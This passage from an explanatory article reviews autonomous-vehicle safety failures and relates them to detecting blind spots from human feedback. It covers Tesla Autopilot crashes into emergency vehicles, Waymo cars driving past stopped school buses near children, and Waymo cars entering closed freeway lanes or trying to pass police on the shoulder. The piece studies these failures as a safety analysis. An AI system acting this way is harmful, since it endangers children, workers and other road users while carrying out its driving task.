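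Each of these cars had a human supervisor, but the supervisors gave little useful feedback. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver braked or steered away between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel. A method that counts a lack of intervention as approval would have recorded those seconds as safe driving. Other drivers presumably took over in time in similar scenes, and their interventions would have conflicted with that record. NHTSA's files don't show whether Tesla collected or compared such interventions.

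Tesla updated its software to improve detection of emergency lights in poor light, which could supply a missing feature. NHTSA asked about the update in October 2021. Another crash of the same type followed in January 2022, but the file does not record whether that car had the update.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to help drivers supervise Autopilot, with stronger warnings and a clearer indication of when it was on. By then, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and judged 467 relevant, at least 13 of them fatal. In 211 of the 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

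The agency closed the investigation in April 2024 and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. Its closing summary does not count crashes involving emergency vehicles separately, so it can't show whether they became rarer.

### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

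Waymo first said the car could not see the flashing lights and stop sign from its angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. If so, the failure was at least partly aliasing, because a bus with hidden signals can look like a parked one. But the car also passed close to the extended arm at the front of the bus and the children getting off, both clues that the bus was not simply parked.

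NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, gives a different cause. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

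Under that explanation, the car recognised that it should stop for the bus, but another rule overrode the decision. The two explanations could apply to different encounters. The recall also shows that an update can create a fault, because the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software earlier without causing this behaviour.

Waymo's monitoring detected an event on the same day as the one in Atlanta. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating why cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and later recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered the fix sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools.

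Austin's school district disagreed. It had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not receive the fix until 17 November, so those five violations do not prove that it failed. But violations continued after the recall, and the district had counted 23 by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

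Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before 20 August, the August release cannot have caused it.

At least one violation after the fix had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so copying the surrounding traffic would have been no safer. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

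A blind-spot model would not have prevented this error, because the car had already stopped and asked for help.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to the Reuters report *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time. The causes of the later violations are still under investigation.

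In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations, so conflicting feedback was available before anyone was hurt. Blad also quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that meant 2,000 a week in the autumn, the 12 citations over about seven weeks would be roughly one in 1,200 encounters. A majority vote would have labelled the cars' behaviour safe, but a method that counts a single confirmed violation as sufficient evidence would have flagged it.

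That flag could have kept the car waiting until somebody found the cause. But the bus cameras could show only that the car had moved too soon. Waymo's engineers needed access to the software to find that two rules conflicted.

### Closed freeway lanes

Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, one of its engineering directors said construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both later caused trouble. The spring events below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

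| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more events of this kind in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events in closed lanes |
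| 9 November | Three more |

Waymo says that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closure signs. If the route-planning software never received information about the signs, it could not distinguish a closed ramp from an open one. Waymo attributes the May events to the wrong priority "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. Under the first explanation, the cars may have detected the closure but still driven between the cones to avoid another hazard. The report does not specify which explanation applies to each case.

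The June software addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, but this fallback helps only if the car suspects a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which can supply information that the sensors miss. This helps less when police stop or slow traffic without notice.

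On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Rivers reports that it briefly used the shoulder. Neither the police nor Waymo has published what the car detected, so it is unclear whether it took the police vehicles for ordinary slow traffic or recognised them and tried to pass anyway.

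California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other cities and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy. It reported no injuries or collisions from the closed-lane events.

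There were 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, so the June software did not solve the problem. These public figures don't show whether it helped, because Waymo's fleet had grown in between. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered.

In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed road beside a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that the first car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones and other vehicles had followed it (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). Choosing a bad place to stop is a different error from driving through a construction zone at speed, but the incident was an early sign that the cars' handling of cones and closures needed attention.

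Passengers can also notice such errors. Elliot Slade told CBS News that the Waymo car he was riding in sped up as it drove through a construction zone in May, despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance. A rider's report could serve as a label, much like a supervisor's intervention, though it would come too late to stop the car.

### What the companies disclose about detecting trouble

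Waymo's cars can recognise some situations that call for caution. According to the recall reports and the investigators' account, these include water that may be too deep, a possible construction zone and a school bus whose signals need confirming. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars also sent requests for help at dark traffic lights. People can name all of these dangers in advance, and Waymo's software appears to have a specific response to each. The documents do not show whether the software can also flag a danger for which it has no category.

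Waymo also looks for patterns across its fleet, which is how its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often. But the company's recall reports don't include how often the cars miss a dangerous state or raise a false alarm, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the warnings are.

The investigation files on Tesla mostly describe checks on the driver. Autopilot gave an alert when it detected that the driver's hands were off the wheel. This check measures whether a supervisor appears to be present, not whether the policy can handle the road ahead.

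None of these documents describes a blind-spot model trained on conflicting human feedback. But in a recall report, a company has to explain a defect and its remedy, not everything it does to train and monitor its software. Waymo, Tesla or another operator could be using such a model without having said so publicly.
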